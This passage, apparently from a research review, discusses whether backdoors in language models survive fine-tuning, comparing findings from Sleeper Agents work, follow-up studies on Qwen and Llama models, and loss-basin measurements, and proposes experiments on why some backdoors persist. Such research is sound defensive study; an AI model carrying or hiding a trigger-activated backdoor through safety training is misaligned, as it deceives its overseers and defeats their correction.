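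The effect of model size is no clearer. The 8B models in the table look slightly harder to clean than the 70B ones, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. But *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out. That paper also tested three backdoored models made by others, including one by Sara Price and one by Cadenza Labs, and fine-tuning on normal answers removed all three backdoors with little damage. In the later experiments, on Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger models mostly kept two backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, but the difference disappeared at a higher one.

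### Measuring the landscape directly

Among the language-model studies described here, only the one by Zhao and colleagues examined the loss around a backdoor. They found narrow basins, and their ordinary backdoors disappeared under harmless fine-tuning. But four of the five Llama backdoors survived fine-tuning on normal answers. These findings need not conflict, because the models, backdoors and amounts of training differ. If ordinary backdoors fade because their basins are narrow, the Llama backdoors that survived should sit in wider ones.

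Researchers could test this on the backdoored models that the Llama team has released. The copies from different stages of training would be especially useful, since persistence generally rises from one stage to the next. Researchers could measure how far the weights can move, both in random directions and in the direction of fine-tuning, before the backdoor loss rises. If that distance grows along with persistence, the width of the minimum is probably the cause. If it stays the same while the overlap between the clean and backdoor gradients shrinks, the missing gradient is the better explanation. Interpolating between a backdoored model, its pirate version and the version retrained to talk normally would also show whether the retrained version had returned to where it started or reached a new region that also contains the backdoor.
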